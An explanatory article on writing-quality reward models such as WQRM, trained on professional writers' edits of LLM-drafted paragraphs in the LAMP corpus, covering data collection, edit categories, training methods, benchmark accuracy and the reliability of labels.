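# Reward models trained on expert edits of AI-generated prose

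## What do the expert edits consist of, and why train on them?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, in place of a human judge. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models to train an LLM towards answers that people prefer and, after training, to choose among several answers it has generated. General-purpose reward models mostly assess how well an answer meets a request, but a smaller group assesses how well the answer is written. Some of this group are trained on professional writers' edits of paragraphs drafted by an LLM. The main example is the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained on a corpus of such edits called LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished).

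The usual recipe for a reward model starts from comparisons. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then applies the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which assumes that every text has a hidden strength and that a judge's choices reflect this strength with some noise. If the reward model gives texts *i* and *j* the scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a judge prefers *i* is

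$$P(i>j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

The probability that one text is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the text leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. Training adjusts the model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Mathematics and programming can often do without such reward models, because a computer can check an answer against a known result or run a program against tests. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), who introduced *LitBench*, a benchmark for models that judge stories, credit the rapid progress in those fields to training on such checkable rewards. A story prompt has countless valid answers, and no rule can pick out the good ones. Experts can, but paying them to read everything an LLM generates would cost far too much. Fein and colleagues cite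 psychological research from 1982 in which expert readers largely agreed when they ranked prose and poetry. A model can learn from that agreement if the training data record it clearly.

### Choosing between two answers, or editing one

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), the paper that introduced LAMP, argues that ordinary preference labels are a rather poor record of writing quality. Its example is a request to describe a meal with one's father at a Japanese restaurant called Miyako's. One response opens with the hum of conversation and the clinking of chopsticks, and another with the narrator parking the car and taking a seat at the bar. The two share almost nothing beyond the restaurant, so a label favouring one doesn't show whether the annotator preferred its opening, pace, details or voice. Both responses may also be poor, but in the standard set-up the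 annotator still has to choose one, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

An edit starts from a single response. In the Miyako's example, the writer cuts the hum and the chopsticks and puts in "we have our father-daughter dinner". The writer also replaces a phrase about the chef's wordless acknowledgement with the fact that father and daughter have been coming for two years, since the mother died, and leaves everything else unchanged. The original and edited versions form a training pair without any further label, on the assumption that the writer improved the text. That assumption can be wrong in a particular case, but it mostly held when other writers later ranked such paragraphs without knowing which were edited.

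The difficulty with ordinary pairs is called credit assignment. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes how two paired outputs can differ in many ways unrelated to the preference, and a model in training cannot tell these from the differences that matter. Pairs with fewer differences give a cleaner signal.

Pairing an LLM's story with a good human one avoids the problem of two bad answers, but it worked poorly in preliminary experiments for *StoryAlign* (2026), a project on reward models for fiction. Training converged quickly and the model performed below par, which the researchers attributed to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between human and LLM stories. The model could probably separate such pairs by recognising machine prose, without learning much about what makes one story better than another. This shortcut is harder to use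 with an edited paragraph, which keeps most of the machine's sentences, but a model could still recognise the phrases the writer added as human.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) directly compares edits with ordinary labels. The researchers tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on several kinds of preference pair built from 277 annotated responses. Ordinary pairs were two ranked answers to one prompt, while edit pairs were an answer and a revision that repaired passages an annotator had disliked. Training on edit pairs worked better than training on ordinary pairs even when the revision repaired only the first disliked passage, and pairing the original with the full rewrite brought a large improvement. This is good evidence for the format, though the experiment is small and tuned a model to write rather than to judge writing, as WQRM does.

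*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), which begins a theoretical study of learning from user edits, treats them as preferences, supervision and rewards together. LAMP supports all three uses because the edited paragraph is both the preferred text of a pair and an example to imitate, and each writer scored the paragraph before and after editing it.

### How LAMP came about

Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted realistic writing tasks, so they began with published prose. They picked self-contained paragraphs from *The New Yorker*'s fiction, from travel, food and personal writing in the *New York Times*, and from the advice column Dear Sugar. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote an open-ended question that each paragraph could answer. The researchers discarded questions that were badly formed or too specific, which left 1,057.

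Turning a paragraph into a writing instruction removes much of its detail. In one *New Yorker* paragraph, a woman follows a crow through unfamiliar streets at dusk and, through a window, sees a man reading. The resulting instruction is to write a vivid sunset scene with some nature, some city and some personal observation. It doesn't mention the crow, and the LLM has to supply its own details.

Three models generated the drafts: GPT-4o (393 paragraphs), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (368) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (296). The drafts averaged 205 words. The prompt named the genre and the publication, asked for the publication's style, and told the model to avoid clichés, overused tropes and ornamental language. The clichés that writers later cut had therefore appeared despite this instruction, so LAMP records faults that a sensible prompt does not remove.

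Eighteen writers, all recruited through the mailing lists of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, edited the drafts over two and a half months. In a web interface, they could select any stretch of text, replace or delete it, and assign the change to one of seven categories. They could make as many edits as they wanted, and made 8,035 in total, about 7.6 per paragraph.

### The seven categories

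The categories came from an earlier trial with eight MFA writers, three of whom later joined the main group. Each writer edited 25 paragraphs and labelled every change in their own words. The 200 paragraphs received about 1,600 edits under 50 different labels. Many labels described the same problem. For example, one writer used "Show don't tell" where another used "Unnecessary because implied". Two of the researchers independently sorted the labels into groups, resolved their disagreements through discussion, and merged the groups into broader categories. They kept a category only if its labels came from at least four of the eight writers, which eliminated about 5% of the labels.

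The examples below are edits from the corpus.

| Category | What the writer objects to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché | A phrase or image worn out by overuse | Loneliness that "settled over her like a heavy blanket" becomes "Her mother would never come back" |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Words that repeat, or spell out what a reader can infer | An expressway, "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape", simply "cast a long shadow" |
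| Purple prose | Ornate language that draws attention to itself | Sobs that leave "a residue of weary resilience" become a run of short sentences, the first of them "She cried" |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on or tangled sentences, missing transitions | One sentence on a drunk man's laughter and slurred speech becomes several |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where a reader needs particulars | "A series of whispered concerns" about a doctor gives way to a list of the pains he treats |
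| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Ill-fitting words, unclear pronouns, needless passives | The sky "seemed to hover" becomes "hovered" |
| Tense inconsistency | Unmotivated shifts between past, present and future | Snowflakes that "began to drift" now "drifted" |

In the trial, all eight writers independently raised clichés, exposition and awkward phrasing. Seven raised missing detail, six raised purple prose, and four, the minimum required, raised each of sentence structure and tense. The last example in the table is an odd example of a tense edit, since both versions are in the past tense and the edit mainly saves words. It would fit just as well under awkward phrasing. So would a habit that one writer, a magazine editor, complained about by email, which was using "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do.

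Still, the list covered what the writers wanted to fix. In the main study they could choose "Other" and name their own category, and they did so for 10 of the 8,035 edits. But they had learned the categories from worked examples and may have been inclined to make their changes fit, so the low number is better evidence that the categories were usable than that they are the natural ones.

The boundaries between edit categories are blurry. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the same 50 paragraphs to three writers, and all three objected to a line in which numbers glare back at the narrator "like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. One had the numbers merely stare, one wrote a livelier image, and one deleted the phrase. Across the 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages that different writers selected was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is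 perfect, and 0.23 when the category also had to match. One writer averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. The disagreement over categories does limited harm to WQRM, because the model learns from whole paragraphs before and after editing and isn't given the categories. But variation in what writers change, and how much, does affect its training data.

### What the edits change

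About 74% of the edits replace one wording with another of roughly similar length. Another 18% are deletions, defined as changes that shorten the text by at least 40 characters, and 8% are insertions, which lengthen it by at least 40. Because writers cut more than twice as often as they added, a model trained on their edits could learn to reward brevity as well as good sentences.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to check how much the edits changed the meaning of the text. They counted a score above 0.6 as preserving the meaning, and 70% of the 6,468 edits that were not deletions scored above that. In a typical one, quarantine days that "stretched like endless corridors" became days that blurred together. The 70% figure is imprecise because the scores cluster around 0.6 and 0.75, so the cut-off splits one of the clusters, and the researchers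 call the distinction fuzzy.

The remaining 30% include edits that change a story's content. In one draft, a character gets "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words" hanging between her and some other people. The writer's version gives her time to think of what to say, then tells the reader what she has kept back, which is that her boyfriend is black. The edit supplies a source of tension that the draft only hinted at. But such changes stay inside one paragraph. A writer who is handed 200 words cannot reorder a plot or drop a character, so Fein and colleagues regard LAMP's localised edits as well suited to stylistic revision but not to preferences between whole stories.

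### The limits of the sample

Most of the corpus is literary fiction, with *The New Yorker* as the source for 815 of the 1,057 paragraphs (77%). Travel writing accounts for 110, food writing for 83, the advice column for 30 and personal essays for 19. The corpus has no news reporting, technical writing or argument. A reward model trained on these edits mainly reflects the standards of literary fiction, so using it to score other kinds of prose requires separate evidence that it works.

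The editors are also a narrow group. Five of the eighteen writers edited 598 paragraphs, 57% of the total, while ten others edited 25 or fewer each. All eighteen were between 26 and 35 years old and had trained in the same sort of programme. Their agreement on what is wrong with a paragraph may partly reflect this shared schooling, and LAMP offers no way to separate that from agreement about quality itself. Working conditions may also have affected the edits. A batch of 25 paragraphs paid $100 and took about three hours, or about seven minutes per paragraph, and the sameness of the drafts made the writers feel robotic themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may have made some edits less thoughtful.

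All the drafts come from three 2024 models. Their faults were so similar that the writers' quality scores did not differ significantly between them, which suggests that the edits capture habits common to LLMs of that time rather than the quirks of one product. The corpus is too old to show whether later models have the same habits.

The two papers give different sizes for LAMP. *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, in the version published by the computing society ACM in April 2025, still reports 1,057 paragraphs. The WQRM paper of the same year reports 1,282 pairs, split into 1,000 for training, 67 for validation and 215 for testing. Neither paper explains the extra 225. Counting each version of the 50 paragraphs that three writers edited would add at most 100 pairs, which leaves at least 125 unexplained. The shares of genres and writers given above therefore apply to the original 1,057 paragraphs,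 and only approximately to the data behind WQRM.

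## How are edited paragraphs turned into a reward model?

One LAMP sample answers a question about waiting in a car for a phone call during torrential rain in La Conchita, California. The draft opens with rain on the roof, "a relentless beat that mirrored the anxiety thrumming through my veins". The writer who edited the draft broke up a long sentence about the flooded streets and, further down, cut a similar image, a drumbeat that "seemed to match the beat of my heart". The writer then scored both versions for quality. In the corpus, the draft has a score of 3.3 and the edited paragraph has 7.0.

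The decimals come from an adjustment. Writers marked on a scale from 1 to 10 but used it very differently: one writer's median mark for an unedited draft was 7, and another's was 2. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore standardised each writer's marks and then stretched the results back to the range from 1 to 10. If $s$ is a mark, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of that writer's marks, the standardised mark is

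$$z = \frac{s-\mu_w}{\sigma_w}$$

This removes differences in severity between writers, but it also removes real differences in the work. A writer who got better drafts, or who edits better than the others, ends up with the same average as everyone else.

### From one sample to four examples

To train WQRM, Chakrabarty and colleagues converted each sample into pairwise and scalar examples. A pairwise example contains both paragraphs, and the correct answer is the number of the better one. A scalar example contains one paragraph, and the correct answer is its score. The La Conchita sample yields two examples of each type.

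| Format | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Draft, then edited version | 2 |
| Pairwise | Edited version, then draft | 1 |
| Scalar | Draft | 3.3 |
| Scalar | Edited version | 7.0 |

Each pair appears in both orders because, if the edited version always came second, a model could get every answer right by choosing the second paragraph. The 1,000 training samples give 2,000 pairwise examples and 2,000 scalar examples, or 4,000 combined. All 4,000 come from the same 1,000 edited paragraphs, so the larger count adds no human judgment.

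The scalar examples preserve the size of the improvement, whereas a pairwise example would look the same if the edit had raised the score from 6.8 to 7.0. The scalar examples also put paragraphs on unrelated subjects on one scale, so a model can learn that the La Conchita draft is weaker than a draft on another subject that scored 5.

Neither format includes the writing instruction. The encoder version of WQRM receives only paragraphs, and the prompt for the pairwise Llama version mentions an instruction but doesn't include it. WQRM's training therefore didn't teach it to penalize revisions that depart from what the user asked for, such as one that changes the La Conchita storm to a heatwave in Rome.

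### The encoder version

The smaller version of WQRM starts from ModernBERT-Large, a language model with about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). ModernBERT is an encoder, so it converts a text into lists of numbers rather than continuing it. According to Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* documentation, the model was trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and accepts up to 8,192 tokens of input. Two LAMP paragraphs fit easily, since each has at most about 400 words.

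For each token $t$ in a paragraph, the last layer of the encoder outputs a vector $h_t$, a long list of numbers. This vector reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself. The next step pools the token vectors into a single paragraph vector $v$. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not specify the kind of pooling, but the usual choice is an average over the paragraph's $n$ tokens:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t$$

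A small final calculation, called a head, turns the paragraph vector into an answer. The scalar head multiplies the vector by a list of learned weights $w$, adds a learned constant $b$, and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Scaling the sigmoid to the writers' range gives, in its simplest form,

$$\hat{s} = 1 + \frac{9}{1+e^{-(w\cdot v+b)}}$$

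The predicted score $\hat{s}$ is 5.5 when $w\cdot v+b$ is 0. To reproduce the La Conchita scores, $w\cdot v+b$ has to be about −1.07 for the draft and 0.69 for the edited version.

Training lowers the mean squared error over the $N$ scalar examples, where $s_i$ is now the adjusted score of paragraph $i$:

$$L_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i-s_i)^2$$

Suppose the model initially predicts 5.5 for both versions. The squared error is 4.84 for the draft and 2.25 for the edited paragraph, so the draft has a larger effect on the weight update. The researchers trained all the weights in both ModernBERT and the head. They chose settings such as the learning rate based on the loss on the validation set, which has only 67 samples.

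#### Order and the pairwise head

For a pairwise example, the encoder processes both paragraphs as one input, with a separator token between them, and produces a vector for each. The pairwise head has no weights of its own. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$c = \frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert}$$

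The similarity then has to become a probability $p$ that the second paragraph is better. The WQRM paper does not give this step. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability:

$$L_P = \begin{cases}-\log p & \text{if paragraph 2 is better}\\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if paragraph 1 is better}\end{cases}$$

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping $v_1$ and $v_2$ leaves $c$ unchanged. If the encoder processed each paragraph separately, both orders of the La Conchita pair would get the same $p$, although their correct answers are opposite. Their combined loss, $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, is lowest at $p=0.5$, so the model could do no better than chance.

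The vectors themselves therefore have to carry the order. Write $f_1(A,B)$ and $f_2(A,B)$ for the vectors of the first and second paragraphs when text $A$ comes before text $B$. The pairwise head can work only if

$$\cos\big(f_1(A,B),f_2(A,B)\big)\neq\cos\big(f_1(B,A),f_2(B,A)\big)$$

This is possible because the encoder processes the paragraphs together, so the vector for a text can change with the text before or after it. Many older encoders also label each token as belonging to the first or second text, using what Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* calls token type IDs. ModernBERT does not use them, according to *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), the post that introduced it, so it has to rely on position. Its rotary position embeddings make one token's influence on another depend on their distance and order. Training has to teach the encoder to use this information to produce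 more similar vectors when the better paragraph is in one place than when it is in the other.

It is an indirect way to learn a preference. A draft and its edited version share most of their sentences, so their vectors probably start out very similar in either order, and the model has 2,000 examples for learning to tell them apart. The Bradley–Terry formula avoids this problem because the difference between two scores changes sign when the texts swap places. The researchers did not report an encoder trained with that formula, so the results for the pairwise version may partly reflect the head they chose.

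The combined version has both heads on one shared encoder and trains on all 4,000 examples. The paper later calls this model simply WQRM. When it scores revisions one at a time, it uses the scalar head, so the pairwise examples affect the score only through the shared encoder.

### The generative version

The larger version starts from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and writes its answer as text. Its prompt describes it as an assistant with knowledge of creative writing and specifies a reply in JSON, a simple data format. For the La Conchita pair, the reply would be a preference of "1" or "2".

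Retraining all 70 billion parameters would be expensive, so Chakrabarty and colleagues used QLoRA, a method that compresses the original weights, leaves them fixed, and trains small additions to them. If $W$ is one of the model's large weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices, and only these change in training.

Scores fit this format badly. The scalar prompt requires an integer, so the La Conchita draft's 3.3 presumably became a 3. Two paragraphs scoring 6.6 and 7.4 would both become 7, and in the benchmark the researchers broke ties at random. The loss also ignores how far a wrong score is from the correct one. It is a cross-entropy loss on the reply's tokens, so it depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the correct score is 7, a model whose top guess is 6 gets the same loss as one whose top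 guess is 1, provided both give 7 the same probability. Under squared error, the loss for a guess of 1 would be 36 times the loss for a guess of 6.

Llama also generated some of the drafts it was trained to judge. The original corpus includes 296 paragraphs from the same model, yet an appendix to the WQRM paper states that the training data contains no Llama responses. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because without those 296 paragraphs only 986 of the 1,282 samples would remain, fewer than the 1,000 used for training alone.

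#### Rationales written by Claude

A generative model can also explain its choice, but LAMP contains no explanations to learn from. The researchers collected five examples from two professional writers, who either compared two paragraphs or assessed one, and had to quote from the text to support their points. They then prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with these examples to write rationales for the training data. They call these rationales "silver" rather than "gold" because a model wrote them instead of a person.

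One silver rationale compares two versions of a paragraph about a family after a father's death. It criticises one for describing the mother's recovery as "a delicate bloom unfurling in the wake of a harsh winter", and favours the other for saying more plainly that she slowly emerged from her grief. Another rationale assesses a single paragraph about a parent and child separating. It criticises the paragraph for explaining feelings that action or detail could have shown, and for being too conventional.

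The researchers used the rationales in two ways. In one, Llama received the paragraphs and the rationale and learned to give the answer. In the other, it received only the paragraphs and learned to write the rationale along with the answer. Llama was not given a rationale at test time in either case.

Training with rationales in the input produced the best Llama results, even though the model receives no rationales at test time. This is surprising because a rationale can almost give away the answer. The one about the grieving family, for example, begins by calling Paragraph 2 more concise and direct. A model could learn to copy the verdict from the rationale and ignore the paragraphs, and it would then do poorly without the rationale. The researchers take the result as evidence that rationales help, but they do not explain why the benefit remains when the rationales are removed.

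### How the versions compare

The WQ benchmark tests all the versions on 4,729 pairwise judgments from five datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. A version that only outputs scores is counted as choosing the paragraph it scores higher.

| Version | Training data | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large | Pairwise and scalar | 74.3% |
| ModernBERT-Large | Scalar | 73.4% |
| ModernBERT-Large | Pairwise | 67.7% |
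| Llama 3.1 70B, best version with rationales | With silver rationales | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three versions without rationales | Pairwise, scalar or both | 47.9% to 60.6% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude from the encoder results that pairwise and scalar training complement each other. The evidence is thin, because adding the pairwise examples to the scalar ones raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, and an accuracy near 74% on this benchmark has a standard error of about 0.8 points. That standard error is based on about 3,300 distinct pairs, since about 1,400 of the benchmark's pairs appear twice, once in each order.

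The scalar encoder's 5.7-point lead over the pairwise one is much harder to attribute to chance. It is also more surprising, because the benchmark consists entirely of comparisons and the scalar encoder never compared two paragraphs in training. The writers' scores may contain more information than a preference does. The cosine head may also have limited the pairwise encoder's performance, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

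Llama did surprisingly badly for a much larger model. Without rationales, its best version was 13.7 points behind the combined encoder, and its worst was slightly below chance. The researchers suggest two causes, QLoRA's restricted form of training and the way the loss function is optimised, but tested neither. The loss explanation fits the scalar version's results well, given the rounding and the token-based loss. It explains less about the pairwise version, where the reply is a single digit and both possible mistakes are equally wrong. Training all of Llama's weights, or giving it a numerical head like ModernBERT's, would help to show which difference matters.

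The small encoder's win does not show that encoders are better at judging prose in general. *Beyond Correctness* reports the opposite ranking on a different benchmark of subjective writing preferences. Generative reward models that write out their reasoning reached 81.8% accuracy there, while standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7%. These models were not trained on LAMP, so their accuracies are not comparable with WQRM's. Size made little difference there either, as models with 27 billion parameters were not consistently better than models with 8 billion.

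### How reliable are the labels?

All the versions depend on two kinds of label, the quality scores and the assumption that the edited paragraph is better than the draft. The scores are more questionable. The writer who edited the La Conchita paragraph also scored both the draft and the edited text, after finishing the edits and knowing which was which. Someone who has just spent several minutes improving a paragraph has an obvious reason to believe it improved. The study design may have strengthened this tendency, because Chakrabarty and colleagues also intended the scores to help writers recognise their own improvement and stay motivated.

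Standardising the marks removes the difference between severe and lenient writers, but if all the writers overrate their own edits, the gap between draft and edited version stays inflated. This matters because the scalar head learns the size of that gap directly. The gap also gives the model a shortcut, because it could eliminate much of the squared error merely by recognising whether a writer had edited a paragraph and giving a high or low score accordingly.

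Some evidence suggests that the scores for drafts reflect more than this. Writers made an average of 10.2 edits to drafts they scored 2, and 2.4 to drafts they scored 10. The correlation between a draft's score and the amount of text changed was in the expected direction but fairly weak, at −0.31. Both measurements also come from the same writer, so they show that writers were self-consistent, but not that another writer would give the same score. The 50 paragraphs edited by three writers could have tested this, but the published comparison covers only which passages the three selected and how they categorised them, not their scores.

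The top of the scale is also uncertain because all the training paragraphs are LLM drafts or edited versions of them. A high score therefore means that a paragraph is good by the standard of edited LLM drafts. The researchers recognised this limit and later retrained WQRM with published human writing added.

The assumption that edits improve a paragraph has better support. In a blind test, twelve of the LAMP writers ranked a draft, its writer-edited version and an LLM-edited version, and nobody judged paragraphs they had already seen or edited. Across 600 rankings, the writer-edited version came first 65% of the time and had an average rank of 1.5, while the draft came last 60% of the time and had an average rank of 2.51. These figures imply that the writer-edited version ranked above the draft in roughly 76% to 85% of the rankings.

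So the assumption is right on average, but a given reader would reject it for about one pair in five. Some of those cases are probably bad edits and others are differences of taste, since agreement among the readers was only moderate (0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1). The readers also came from the same group of writers as the editors, so the test cannot show whether a wider public would agree. In the training data, every edited paragraph still counts as the better one, including those that most of these readers would have ranked below the draft.

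## Which writing flaws does the model learn to catch?

WQRM gives a paragraph a single score and does not identify the flaws behind it. It had no list of flaws to learn from, only the LAMP writers' edits, and the writers changed some things far more often than others. The table shows how the 8,035 edits break down, using shares reported by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the average of 7.6 edits per paragraph.

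| Category | Share of edits | Edits in an average paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | 2.1 |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | 1.5 |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | 1.4 |
| Cliché | 17% | 1.3 |
| Purple prose, missing detail and tense combined | 17% | 1.3 |

Almost half of the edits repair phrasing or sentence structure. Missing detail, the only category that calls for new content, shares the last row with two others. WQRM was therefore trained on many more repairs to clumsy wording than additions to thin material. Counting edits understates the additions somewhat, because adding a missing detail may take a whole sentence, while fixing an awkward phrase often takes only one new word.

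The mix of flaws was similar for all three drafting models. GPT-4o's drafts had more purple prose and Llama's had more needless exposition, but Chakrabarty and colleagues describe these differences as minor.

Original drafts that the writer scored higher for quality needed fewer fixes for awkward phrasing and clichés. The number of edits for exposition and missing detail stayed roughly constant regardless of the score.

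This probably affects what the scalar version of WQRM learned. It has to predict a lower score for a draft than for its edited version, and every category of edit helps with that. It also has to predict that one unedited draft scored 3 and another 7, and awkward phrasing and clichés are much better clues to that difference. So WQRM may well penalise a cliché more heavily than a passage that over-explains, even though the writers edited both flaws about equally often.

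Some of the flaws are particular words and phrases. "Unspoken" appears in about 15% of the drafts. "Sense of", "weight of" and "mix of" are also common in the drafts but rare or absent in the published paragraphs that inspired the writing tasks. Chakrabarty and colleagues also searched for repeated grammatical patterns by replacing each word with its part of speech. One pattern covers "a mix of fear and", "a sense of wonder and" and "a flicker of hope or", and writers edited 54% of its occurrences.

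An encoder can use phrases like these as a sign of an unedited draft without learning why they are stale. The signal is noisy, though, because the writers left 46% of such phrases in place, so they also appear in the edited paragraphs that count as good writing.

### Good writing as an absence of flaws

The WQRM paper does not formally define good writing. It comes closest in an aside, where Chakrabarty and colleagues explain good writing standards as "fewer clichés, avoiding revealed subtext, and minimal use of ornamental/purple prose". Revealed subtext means stating outright what a scene already implies. The paper's introduction also lists clichés, purple prose, poor sentence structure and unnecessary exposition as the typical faults of LLM text.

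All of these are things to avoid. Neither list includes missing detail, the LAMP category that comes closest to describing what good prose contains. In the trial that produced the categories, writers used labels such as "Creating a scene", "Deepening internality" and "Adding Voice" for edits that addressed it.

Defining quality this way is practical because a writer can find a cliché and replace it, whereas a lack of wit or surprise can't be traced to a particular phrase. The faults were also common enough in the drafts that removing them made a visible difference, which the blind rankings confirmed.

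But a paragraph can avoid every listed fault and still be dull. The following example has no clichés, revealed subtext or ornament, but it also has little content: "The bus was late. She waited at the stop and looked at her phone. Then the bus came and she got on." The WQ benchmark has no set of deliberately plain, empty paragraphs to test whether WQRM would overrate them.

The definition can also be too strict. A novelist may have a pompous character speak in clichés, and Chakrabarty and colleagues accept in the LAMP paper that clichés occasionally work and that elaborate prose can be original. The definition also omits humour, rhythm, factual accuracy and the quality of an argument. The researchers left out originality on purpose, because they treat a text's content and its writing standards as separate, though related.

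### Applying the edits one at a time

If WQRM has learned to recognise flaws, its score should rise as a writer removes them. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this on the held-out LAMP test set. They reversed the writers' edits, about eight per passage, then reapplied them one at a time and scored every intermediate version. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, or about 1.6 points over eight edits.

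The steady rise in the median score is fairly good evidence that WQRM can register partial improvement, even though it was trained only on paragraphs with none of the edits or all of them. If it had learned to give one low score to anything that looked unedited and one high score to anything that looked edited, the median would have stayed low for the first few edits and then jumped once about half of the paragraphs looked edited.

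This is less impressive than it may seem, because the design of the encoder makes a gradual rise likely. Suppose that the paragraph vector $v$ is an average of $n$ token vectors, and that an edit replaces a set of tokens $E$ with the same number of new ones. If the vectors outside $E$ stay about the same, the edit changes the input to the scalar head's sigmoid by

$$w\cdot(v'-v) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\in E} w\cdot(h'_t-h_t)$$

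where $v'$ and $h'_t$ are the vectors after the edit. Each edit thus contributes its own share, and the eight shares add up to the full difference between draft and edited version. A model that has learned only to separate the two endpoints will tend to put the intermediate versions between them. The formula is a simplification, since an edit also affects the vectors of nearby tokens, but it explains how a graded score could arise without any training on intermediate texts.

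The test is even less informative about which flaw the score responds to, because a single edit usually changes several things. In one LAMP draft, a woman glances down the hallway, "suddenly aware of how quiet it was for a Tuesday evening". The writer changed the whole sentence to "It was eerily quiet for a Tuesday evening". The edit halves the length, removes a character's action, drops "suddenly" and replaces an LLM's wording with a person's. It also adds "eerily quiet", which is arguably a cliché. If the score rises, any of the first four changes could be the reason.

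Chakrabarty and colleagues report neither a breakdown by category nor a control for length. The breakdown should be easy to produce, because every LAMP edit already has a category label. It would show, for example, whether removing a cliché raises the score more than fixing a verb tense.

Length matters because the writers shortened text more often than they lengthened it. Six of the eighteen writers, who edited about a third of the paragraphs, relied on deletions more than the others. Scoring insertions separately would help, because if the score also rises when a writer adds a sentence of detail, brevity can't be the whole explanation.

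Every edit in the test came from a trained writer trying to improve a paragraph, so a model that gave higher scores to almost any human rewording would have produced the same result. A further control would be to score changes that don't improve the text, such as swapping one ordinary phrase for another. Adding flaws to a good paragraph, one category at a time, would test more directly which ones WQRM can catch.

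### Does the score catch "slop"?

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tested WQRM on a different idea of bad writing. "Slop" is a popular term for low-quality AI-generated text. They asked 19 people, mostly from language technology and writing, what it means and sorted the answers into seven codes. The test is independent of LAMP's texts and writers but not entirely of its researchers, because Chakrabarty worked on both projects.

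To train another model, they also matched LAMP's categories to the slop codes. The table shows the result.

| Slop code | Typical problem | Matching LAMP category |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | Cliché, awkward phrasing, tense |
| Coherence | Text that is hard to follow | Poor sentence structure |
| Density | Many words with little information | Exposition |
| Structure | Repetition or formulaic patterns | Exposition |
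| Relevance | Text that does not serve the question or task | Missing detail |
| Factuality | False or invented claims | None |
| Bias | One-sidedness, or no point of view where one is needed | None |

LAMP doesn't cover factuality or bias, so WQRM had no direct way to learn about them. For example, one news article credits a named Princeton scientist with a quotation comparing climate change to steroids for the weather. All the annotators marked the attribution as inaccurate. The sentence is clear and grammatical, so training on style edits gives a model little basis for lowering its score.

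Relevance also corresponds only loosely to missing detail. Advice that running is good for the heart is irrelevant to someone who asked how to improve a marathon time, however detailed it is. WQRM sees only the paragraph, not the question, so it cannot detect the irrelevance.

Three professional copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, annotated 150 news articles and 100 short answers to search queries. Some of the news articles were written by humans and others by AI. The copy-editors first decided whether each text was slop, then highlighted problem passages and assigned codes to them. Shaib and colleagues split the news articles into paragraphs to match WQRM's training data, then compared WQRM's scores with the copy-editors' judgments.

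| Correlation of WQRM's score with | News | Search answers |
|---|---|---|
| The yes-or-no slop label | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| The number of highlighted passages | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Shaib and colleagues report these figures without a minus sign but take them to mean that text with more problems tends to score lower. If they are ordinary linear correlations, the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the news label and 23% in the number of highlighted passages.

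Part of the weakness comes from the label, which was too inconsistent for any score to follow closely. The copy-editors agreed poorly on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was slightly below 0 for one pair and no higher than 0.29 for any other. Kappa can be misleadingly low when few texts get a label, and only about a third did here, but an alternative measure still gave just 0.12 to 0.42.

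The copy-editors agreed much more on where the problems were than on how to label them, with an overlap of 0.65 to 0.80 between their highlighted passages. This may explain why WQRM tracks the number of highlighted passages better than their labels. The 0.48 for news is respectable for a model trained mostly on edited fiction.

WQRM did worse on search answers than on news, and slop in the search answers had less to do with style. Its strongest predictors there were factual errors and poor structure, while the significant predictors in news included tone and coherence, which are closer to what WQRM learns from LAMP. But the search answers also averaged only 55 words, compared with 150 to 400 for a LAMP paragraph, and most of their scores fell between 5.5 and 7.0. The short length or the narrow range of scores could have lowered the correlation regardless of the type of flaw.

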